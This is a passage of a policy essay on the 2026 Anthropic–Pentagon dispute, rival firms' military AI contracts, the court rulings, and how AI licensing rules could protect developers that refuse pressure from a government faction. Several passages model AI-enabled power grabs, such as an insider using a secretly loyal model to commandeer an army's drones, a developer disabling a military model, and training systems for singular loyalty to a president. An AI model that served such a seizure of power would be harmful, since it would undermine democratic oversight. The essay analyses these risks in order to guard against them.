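OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It published some of the contract language, so readers can compare it with what Anthropic sought.

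| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Wide use with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, including bulk collection of public information | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information; from 2 March, no deliberate domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
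| Developer's control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs its own safeguards, in the cloud only, with its cleared staff involved |

The Pentagon had refused Anthropic's request for a ban on bulk collection of Americans' public information, such as location and financial records bought from data brokers, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*. The first version of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon did not explicitly cover such data either. On 2 March, after heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that did. They also agreed that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the service without a new agreement. So OpenAI obtained a written limit close to one that the Pentagon had just denied Anthropic. However, the new clause applies only to intentional surveillance, so officials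 could argue that it doesn't cover information gathered during other work.

The weapons clause depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published clause gives a date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but not for its reference to "law, regulation, or Department policy". OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself.

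Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. After delivering a model, it couldn't see the military's requests, alter the model, or shut it down. OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a violation, because it runs the safeguards and has staff involved. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy sees the threat to walk away from the contract as OpenAI's only way to make the government comply, and points out that Anthropic had also assumed it was free to leave. The punishment of Anthropic made that threat riskier for OpenAI. Altman admitted he worried about a later dispute over what was legal. The published terms give no role to a court, an inspector or Congress, so enforcement depends on OpenAI's willingness to confront the Pentagon.

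The Pentagon also let OpenAI keep more technical control than Anthropic had, although Michael had justified the designation partly by the risk that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a military operation. OpenAI may have less control now. In June, a presidential memo required vendors to get government approval before switching off, weakening or changing a model that troops rely on (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

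### Support from rivals' staff, executives and trade bodies

Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic more openly than the companies did. On 26 February more than 100 Google workers asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for similar limits on military use of Gemini (Fortune, 2026). A larger open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. Its signatories recognised the problem that divide-and-rule models describe, warning that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

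On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that they signed in a personal capacity and warned of damage to the whole American AI industry. At least one person, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over OpenAI's agreement.

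| Date in 2026 | What employees signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Letter to Dean about limits on Gemini | More than 100, all from Google |
| Late February | "We Will Not Be Divided" | More than 450, almost 400 of them from Google |
| 9 March | Court brief for Anthropic | More than 30 |
| 10 March | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 900 |
| Late April | Letter against Google's classified agreement | Close to 600, all from Google |
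| 4 May | The same letter | About 1,000 |

OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and Altman publicly called it "a very bad decision". The company also asked officials to settle with Anthropic and to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had received. But its own agreement with the Pentagon provided a replacement for Claude on the day of the blacklisting, when refusing to sign would have helped Anthropic most.

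Personal hostility made cooperation harder. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Altman replied indirectly that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court in Washington, but neither company filed one in its own name. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians, among others.

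Four technology trade associations also backed Anthropic in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They argued that government procurement rules protect no one if an agency can turn a dispute over contract terms into a security designation. Their members had spent weeks trying to learn from social media posts whether they had to rebuild products that used Claude. Companies can object through a trade association without any one of them standing out, which may matter when officials are punishing individual firms. But the associations were defending fair treatment of contractors, and did not ask their members to adopt Anthropic's limits or refuse to take over its work.

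Soon after the designation, Duffy criticised Boeing, Lockheed, Palantir, Amazon and Google for saying almost nothing in public. She called their silence "acquiescence to a precedent" that officials would eventually use against them too.

### Why Google's staff succeeded in 2018 but not in 2026

In 2018 Google's leaders at first resisted the staff campaign against Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to analyse drone footage. After several employees resigned, Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

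Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to cover classified work while its researchers protested, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the agreement by the time news of it leaked. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

The terms of Google's agreement appear weaker than OpenAI's. The agreement says Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts interviewed for Beatrice Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use. Alex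 Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, wrote that Google could not veto any use. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

Refusing had become riskier for Google since 2018, when it stood to lose a contract. By April 2026 Google had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Google's leaders could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Its employees had less hope that a refusal would stop anything, because these competitors had agreed before Google decided, whereas in 2018 competitors took over Maven only after Google withdrew.

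Employees had also lost some power inside Google. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told the reporter that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had weakened workers' position, and she thought companies hoped AI might replace engineers. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

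Google's leaders had probably also become more willing to do military work. In February 2025, a year before the Anthropic dispute, the company removed its pledge about weapons and surveillance from its website. The accounts of why employees failed come mostly from people who opposed the agreement, and nobody can tell from one case which change mattered most.

Pressure achieved more at OpenAI than at Google. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT and some employees objected, and Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The surveillance clause of 2 March addressed one of the main complaints, but the agreement remained in place. OpenAI had announced its agreement and published some of the terms, which gave critics something specific to attack, whereas Google had negotiated quietly.

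### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. According to MeriTalk, the split rulings meant that Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

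On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252, the law at issue, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Lin saw other signs that officials didn't fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and agencies were seeking access to Mythos, Anthropic's new model. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

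On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that neither word implies a bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic argued that it had no remote off-switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

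The majority also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions about AI policy. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the officials' motive in her case. The majority had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252, which it considered a narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was meant for subversion carried out by deception, and that a contractor that openly enforces limits in its contract is neither subverting nor deceiving anyone. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

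Her warning matters most for rival developers. Under the majority's reading, any company that can limit how the government uses its AI, and insists on doing so, might count as a supply chain risk. That could include OpenAI, which kept control of its safeguards. Burke Kappler wrote in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a protection against foreign spying into a "potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but Henderson reached much the same view.

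On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

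### The government's case against a supplier's veto

Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can dismiss a private company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the "Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company". If every supplier could add its own moral limits, the armed forces would have to follow different rules for each product, none of which came from an election or a vote in Congress.

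According to Common Dreams, a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On this view, the Pentagon was asking only for the freedom to use the product within the law, which it could expect from any supplier, and Congress and the courts should change the law if it allows too much surveillance.

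Officials also had practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Commanders can't plan on using a weapon or an intelligence system if its supplier might refuse permission during a battle. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

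Concern about coups strengthens the argument, since an insider could misuse a supplier's power to switch off or alter an army's AI. Anyone who wants to protect a government from AI companies' leaders should hesitate to let those leaders decide which military orders their systems will carry out.

Amodei accepted much of this. He said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported his view that private companies can't decide such issues in the long run and that Congress must set limits. He thought some uses were legal only because the law had not yet caught up with AI.

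The government's argument is strong on who should decide how the military fights. It supports switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but gives much less support to banning every military contractor from doing business with the company. It also depends on the government staying within the law and on other institutions deciding what the law is. A government faction could make the same argument while bypassing the courts and Congress, and a supplier with no right to refuse could not object until a court had ruled.

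### Replacing Anthropic without silencing it

The Pentagon needed only one good substitute for Claude and soon had several. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven firms to put their AI on classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a newer startup. It added Oracle later that day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some were already under contract and others were still settling details. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that he wanted "diversity of supply". Constantin reported that by September officials had moved about 90 per cent of the classified AI workload away from Anthropic.

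Forethought recommends dividing purchases in this way as a defence against an insider at one company. The same policy made it easier for the government to do without a company that refused. Having several suppliers therefore restrains officials only if the suppliers insist on similar limits, and these suppliers did not.

Replacing Claude still took more than six months, and officials still wanted Anthropic's best work throughout. Despite the ban, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, which has strong cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" and that Trump had said the company was "shaping up". A wide capability gap makes an insider more dangerous, but it can also protect a company that refuses a government faction, because a developer is harder to punish when its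 rivals can't match its model.

Anthropic could still sue and speak out because it was a separate company with other customers. The public learned from its lawsuit what Hegseth had said in a private meeting and what Michael had written while his department was calling the company a threat. Rivals' employees could support Anthropic in court, and the trade associations could describe the harm to other contractors. By contrast, engineers who object inside a government department can be overruled or dismissed, and they seldom have a business of their own that would let them keep objecting.

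That freedom was not secure. After the designation, more than 100 worried business customers contacted Anthropic, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's injunction suspended the ban on dealings with military contractors within a month, but a government faction that ignored the courts could have kept enforcing it.

Nobody asked a developer to help cancel an election or defy a court. OpenAI and Google could believe they were supplying a lawful government, so their agreements don't show that they would help with an open coup. Anthropic's refusal was also less drastic than resisting a coup would be. It declined new terms, kept supplying Claude during the transition and offered to help its replacement. The case is closer to the early stages of an executive takeover, when officials ask for things that each have a legal justification. Anthropic judged that the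 law left too much room for abuse, while its two main rivals accepted a lawful-use standard with weaker limits.

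## How control of licences affects a developer's ability to refuse

A company that turns down a government contract can usually keep serving its other customers. Anthropic did so after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, and the income from those customers helped it fight in court. A licensed developer would be in a weaker position, because the government that wanted its help could also stop it from training frontier models. Several developers are meant to act as a check on the state, but the state would decide whether each of them could operate.

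The United States does not yet license frontier AI training, so the closest evidence comes from television stations, which need federal licences, from phone and internet companies that received secret demands for data, and from law firms that the president tried to cut off from government.

### How officials can put pressure on a licence holder

If a licence has to be renewed, officials can punish a developer without revoking it. US television licences last eight years, and according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), stations can generally keep operating while it decides on renewal. AI licences would probably be shorter because the technology changes quickly. With one-year licences, every developer would need four renewals in a presidential term. If a developer had to stop training while it waited, the regulator could close it by delaying the decision. Even if training could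 continue, a delay would add legal fees and make some investors less confident.

Officials might also add licence conditions that require developers to hand over unreleased models, or to train their systems to put presidential directives first. The second condition could make singular loyalty, which Forethought treats as a danger, a legal requirement. A developer that rejected such a condition would lose the right to train, whereas rejecting the same term in a contract would lose it only one customer. The condition would also bind every developer at once, so nobody could buy a model that wasn't subject to it.

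Inspections are harder to object to, because inspectors need to see internal models to catch an insider. But hostile officials could use the same access to collect trade secrets, learn which employees had objected to a demand, or gather minor breaches to punish later. Answering officials also takes time. In 2026 the FCC gave ABC's stations 30 days to prepare renewal applications, a task that experts told NPR's Eric Deggans can take a year (WSHU, 2026).

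A regulator may also have power over mergers and investments. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned the CBS network, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over a CBS interview. About three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's $8 billion merger with Skydance, which had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC's chairman denied any link between the settlement and the approval. Frontier developers need large amounts of outside money and computing power, so a blocked deal could hurt them badly. A regulator can block a deal by delaying until the other party gives up, which leaves no decision to challenge.

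Suspending a developer's licence is the fastest way to use it as pressure. A developer that could not train for 60 days would lose about half of a four-month lead, and some of its researchers might leave for rivals. It could still earn money if the licence covered only training, but if the licence also covered sales, a suspension would cut off its income just as it needed to pay for a lawsuit.

The threat of losing its licence can be enough to deter a developer from refusing. Suppose that, in the payoff table for two developers, this loss cut the score of a developer that refused alone to −20. A developer should then refuse only if it were at least about 93 per cent sure that its rival would refuse too.

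### Jimmy Kimmel and ABC's licences

On 17 September 2025 Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, attacked ABC on a podcast over remarks by its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, saying the matter could go "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owns dozens of local ABC affiliates, said it would stop showing Kimmel, and ABC suspended him. Sinclair, another owner of local stations, also dropped him.

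The FCC licenses stations, not networks, so the pressure reached ABC partly through other companies. Nexstar also needed the FCC's approval to buy its competitor Tegna for $6.2 billion, though it said it had not spoken to the commission before deciding. An AI developer could be pressured in the same way if the companies that run its data centres needed something from the regulator.

ABC put Kimmel back on air after six days. By then customers had cancelled subscriptions to services owned by Disney, ABC's parent company, and some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, had criticised Carr. Rival hosts defended Kimmel on their own programmes. Nexstar and Sinclair restored the show three days after ABC did. Carr had never issued an order, so ABC had no formal decision to appeal.

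On 27 April 2026 Trump told ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke. The next day an official in the FCC's Media Bureau signed a two-page order directing the stations ABC owns to apply for renewal by 28 May (FCC, 2026). That was at least two years early, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The stated reason was possible discrimination in Disney's diversity programmes. The FCC had not demanded early renewal for more than half a century, and had never reviewed all of a network's own stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

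ABC filed the applications on time. The commission's database then briefly listed the eight licences as expired. Disney said the FCC had attributed this to a "technical maneuver" for processing the applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Returns ABC TV Licenses to Original Dates After Mixup* (2026). In June some viewers and advocacy groups tried to deter Disney from giving in by asking the FCC to deny the renewals if the company struck a deal to keep its licences, according to Law360's *ABC Viewers Seek License Denials If Disney Cuts FCC Deal*.

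ABC sued on 18 August, 16 weeks after the order. At a hearing in October, its lawyer compared the review to a guillotine and said it was already affecting editorial decisions weeks before the midterm elections, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026). On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan stopped the review. She wrote that this was "not a close case", finding that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech and that the prospect of losing a licence was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

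*Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, by Kunzelman and Bedayn, reported that the judge declined to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce the network, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. Carr's 2025 podcast remark was an informal threat of this kind, and it worked for six days. The FCC called the ruling wrong and expects to win the case eventually.

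The stations stayed on air for the seven months between the FCC's order and the injunction because a rule lets them operate while a renewal is pending. Without that rule, ABC might have had to give in before a judge could intervene.

### Qwest and the telephone companies

After the September 2001 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked large US telephone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. USA Today revealed the programme in May 2006 and reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had helped, while Qwest had refused. Verizon and BellSouth disputed that they had helped, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had agreed to supply records in bulk.

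Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority. According to his lawyer, it had none and did not want to seek any, and Nacchio concluded that handing over the records would break customer privacy law. USA Today reported that Qwest suggested taking the request to the court that oversees intelligence surveillance, and that the NSA refused because the court might not agree.

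NSA officials reportedly told Qwest that it was the only large company refusing to cooperate, and that it might lose future classified work if it kept refusing. Coup plotters use the first kind of claim to pressure hesitant commanders. Qwest could not check whether it was true, because its rivals' dealings with the NSA were also secret, but it still refused. Nacchio, its chief executive, left in June 2002, and his successor ended the talks in late 2004.

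In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading over shares he had sold in 2001. He argued that he had expected Qwest to win secret government contracts, and alleged that the NSA had withheld one because he had turned down a request in February 2001. No court found that the government had retaliated, and the conviction stood. The case shows how hard it would be to prove retaliation when both the request and the contract are classified, but it does not show that refusing ruined him.

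The companies accused of helping got better treatment from Congress. After customers brought dozens of lawsuits, Congress passed a law in July 2008 that gave the companies immunity if the government certified that it had told them the surveillance was lawful. A federal judge dismissed the suits the following year. Other companies could reasonably expect similar protection if they helped in a future emergency. AI developers might expect it too, which would make them less afraid of prosecution and so give them less reason to resist.

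### Yahoo's secret court challenge

Yahoo was able to contest government surveillance orders in court. A law passed in August 2007 let the government order internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Yahoo received such orders that autumn and refused to comply. It argued that the orders violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches because they would also collect Americans' messages. The government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to compel Yahoo to comply.

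The court ruled against Yahoo in April 2008 and would not let it wait for the appeal. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. After n weeks the total would have been

7 × $250,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which is about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. Yahoo began to comply on 12 May and lost its appeal on 22 August. If it had held out until then, 14 full weeks of fines would have come to about $28.7 billion, roughly four times its revenue for 2007. Yahoo had the right to appeal, but it could not afford to keep refusing while it did so.

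Secrecy also deprived Yahoo of allies. The appeals court published a version of its opinion in January 2009 without naming the company, and the public did not learn that it was Yahoo until 2013. Other internet companies could not plan a common response to a case they did not know about, and customers could not reward Yahoo for fighting it. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that officials used the ruling to convince other companies that the demands were constitutional. A failed challenge by one company can therefore make its rivals less likely to resist.

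### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

Early in 2025 Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and officials, and required government contractors to disclose whether they used the firms. A law firm doesn't need a presidential licence to practise, but for a firm whose clients depend on the government, these measures had almost the same effect as revoking one.

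Paul Weiss settled within a week of Trump's executive order against it. Eight other firms settled by mid-April to avoid orders of their own. Wehle (2026), in *Big Law's Billion-Dollar Capitulation*, puts the free legal work that the nine firms promised at about $940 million. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and each won before a different judge, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A judge temporarily blocked much of the order against Perkins Coie six days after Trump signed it.

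In an email to staff, Brad Karp, the chairman of Paul Weiss, explained why the firm settled. Michaels (2026) recounts Karp's reasoning in *WILL THE BIG COWERING LAW FIRMS NOW STAND UP TO TRUMP*, a blog post hostile to the firms that settled. Karp had prepared to sue but concluded that even an injunction might not save the firm, because clients had already said they could not stay with a firm the administration disliked. He had hoped other firms would support Paul Weiss, but wrote that some were trying to take its clients and lawyers.

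In April 2025, more than 500 other firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, although none of the country's 20 largest by revenue did. Law firms backed the four again a year later in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026). But Rubino (2025), in *Not Content To Sell Out Their Own Principles*, accused Kirkland & Ellis, one of the nine, of wanting its rivals to settle as well. If every large firm had settled, clients would have had less reason to think worse of Kirkland for doing so.

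Kirkland promised $125 million in free legal work and had provided at least $11.8 million by November 2026, only about 9 per cent. ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026) reports that this included about $4 million for the Commerce Department and $2.2 million for the Pentagon. Kirkland turned down some requests, including one concerning the Postal Service's handling of mail ballots, so a company that gives in once may still refuse a more troubling demand later.

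The firms still faced trouble after settling. They lost some lawyers, and congressional Democrats are investigating the agreements. Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight* reported that the Justice Department subpoenaed the firms in July 2026 for communications about the deals. Large firms have been mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration, which Masnick attributes partly to intimidation. Smaller firms with less to fear have taken on many of those cases, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*.

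The four victories are not final. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals and then changed its mind, and the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reported that the court let it continue. The department made little headway at the hearing on 14 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026). But Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reported its lawyer's argument that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if the reason was that someone had refused to pay a $1 million bribe. Developers that do classified work need clearances for their staff, so if the government won on this point, officials could still put strong pressure on them, whatever the terms of an AI licence. The appeals were still pending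 in early November.

### What separated those that refused from the rest

| Who faced pressure | Public or secret | Was there an order to challenge? | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, from 2001 | Secret | No | Refused | Stayed out; retaliation alleged but not proved |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Secret | Yes, in a secret court | Refused, then complied | Lost twice |
| Nine law firms, 2025 | Public | Only for Paul Weiss | Settled | Promised about $940 million of work |
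| Four law firms, 2025 | Public | Yes | Sued | Won; appeals pending |
| ABC, September 2025 | Public | No | Suspended Kimmel | Restored him after six days |
| ABC, 2026 | Public | Yes | Complied, then sued | Won an injunction |

The companies that refused and won had a formal order to challenge, in an open court that could act before they ran out of money. ABC is the most useful comparison because it yielded in 2025 but refused in 2026, although it depended on the FCC for its licences both times. In 2025 it faced a vague threat, and local stations had already dropped the show. By 2026 it had a written order, had seen how its customers reacted when it gave in, and knew that the four law firms had won.

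Dependence on the state still matters, but it is often indirect. The law firm Paul Weiss worried more about losing clients who needed federal contracts than about losing its own. ABC had to worry about Nexstar, which owned many of its affiliate stations and needed federal approval for a merger. Counting only a developer's own government contracts would therefore understate how easily officials could hurt it, because its cloud provider, investors and largest customers all need things from the same government.

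Rivals' behaviour seems to have influenced these decisions but not determined them. Karp cited the lack of support from other firms, yet Qwest refused after hearing that every competitor had agreed. The NSA had no court order compelling Qwest to help, so the company could refuse without breaking the law. The orders to Yahoo were legally binding, and it had to comply when its first challenge failed. A licence condition would be more like those orders than the NSA's request to Qwest.

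These cases are well known because they became public. The sample leaves out companies that gave in quietly, and any that refused and lost their business without explaining why. Yahoo's case would be missing too if the documents had stayed secret. The sample could therefore make refusal look more common, or more successful, than it is.

None of the cases was a coup, either. Officials wanted data, free legal work or a comedian taken off the air, and the companies could expect working courts and another election. A developer asked to help overturn the constitution would have a much stronger reason to refuse, but might not be able to rely on the courts for protection.

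### Licence terms that would protect refusal

The law could allow a regulator to revoke a licence only for listed causes, such as failing a security audit or hiding a training run. US broadcasters, by contrast, must serve "the public interest", a phrase so broad that FCC chair Brendan Carr could apply it to jokes about the president. A narrow list would prevent such broad readings, but officials could still use a listed cause as a pretext. For example, the FCC said it was reviewing ABC's licences under its rules against employment discrimination, which are quite specific. Judges would therefore also need to ask whether the regulator treated other developers with similar faults the same way.

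A licensing body outside one person's control is harder to create in the United States than it was a year ago. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three serving commissioners, strongly opposed the review of ABC's licences and urged other broadcasters to "choose courage over capitulation" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). But she couldn't stop the review, because the order came from the commission's staff. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). Requiring a majority or even a unanimous vote would therefore protect developers only until the president replaced the members who dissented.

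Congress could instead require the regulator to ask a federal court to revoke a licence, which would stay in force until the court agreed. Federal judges serve for life, so a president can't dismiss them for their rulings. A government faction would then have to persuade a judge as well as its own appointees. The regulator could still inspect developers, set technical standards and bring cases.

Court review before a suspension takes effect would protect a developer when delay does the most damage. US administrative law already requires agencies to give most licence holders written notice and a chance to correct a fault before suspending their licences. It makes an exception when public health or safety requires faster action. A regulator would probably invoke that exception in every case involving frontier AI, so an AI licensing law would have to define it more narrowly. The law should also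 let a developer's lawyers see classified evidence and stop fines from growing during a serious legal challenge, since Yahoo had a hearing but no protection from the fines.

The law could forbid the regulator from penalising a developer for refusing an unlawful order. Because nobody may know whether an order is lawful until a court rules, and a faction that plans carefully will make its requests look legal, the protection would have to cover good-faith refusals until then. The regulator might still punish a refusal under a pretext, so the law could require it to prove that it would have imposed any penalty within, say, six months of a refusal anyway. Congress would also have to avoid granting immunity afterwards to companies that complied, as it did for telecommunications companies in 2008.

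This would give developers' executives more power to obstruct an elected government, which the Pentagon saw as the danger in Anthropic's limits. One way to limit that power is to separate the government's role as a customer from its role as a regulator. If a developer refused, officials could still cancel its contract and buy from a rival, but they could not take away its licence. The developer would lose some business but keep its ability to train models, sue and warn the public. The separation fails if the department that buys AI also advises the regulator on whom to license.

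### When a regulator has to act fast

Safeguards that slow the regulator down also protect a developer that deserves to lose its licence. Such a developer might be about to release a model that helps people build biological weapons, or its chief executive might be using a secretly loyal model to break into an army's drones. ABC got its injunction 99 days after filing its lawsuit. If the regulator had to wait that long for permission to act, an insider's coup could be over before then, especially if AI does a month's thinking in a day. An insider could also use every right of appeal to gain time.

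Aviation law offers a compromise in which the regulator can act first but can't keep an emergency order in force for months without outside review. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline or pilot immediately in an emergency. The airline or pilot then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to decide whether there really is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days.

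The harm done by abusive suspensions depends on how long they last, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one emergency suspension in ten concerns a real danger and prevents 100 units of harm, while the other nine are retaliation and each do 10 units of harm a week. The average suspension then prevents 10 units of harm. If a court takes eight weeks to lift the abusive ones, abuse does an average of 0.9 × 80 = 72 units of harm per suspension, far more than the power prevents. If the court takes five days, the average falls to about 6.4 units and the power is worth having. But if only one suspension in twenty concerned a real danger, the power would do slightly more harm than good even with a five-day limit. This assumes that the court can always tell real dangers from retaliation.

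Courts can also act quickly on request, as they did for Perkins Coie. A regulator could ask a judge for an emergency order against an insider without first telling the company, much as police obtain a search warrant. The order could cover only what the danger required, such as stopping one training run or cutting an executive's access to a model. That might defeat the insider's plot while the rest of the company kept working and could help investigators.

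The law could also limit the emergency power by letting the regulator suspend one developer for five days on its own authority, but requiring a judge's approval before it suspends a second. An insider's coup starts inside one company, so the regulator would rarely need to suspend a second to stop it. A government faction, however, would want no capable developer left to object. It could still suspend its strongest critic first and expect the others to stop objecting for fear of being suspended too.

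## Whether a single national project could be made as safe

Licence terms can protect private developers from officials, but a single national project would leave no private frontier developers to protect. A government faction could give orders directly to the project's staff. However, no company executive would have frontier AI to use in a coup attempt.

In December 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single project with several developers in a note for Forethought, which they updated in March 2025. Their best guess is that merging Western developers into one project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. But they call the overall effect very unclear and list several ways they could be wrong.

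### How one project would concentrate power

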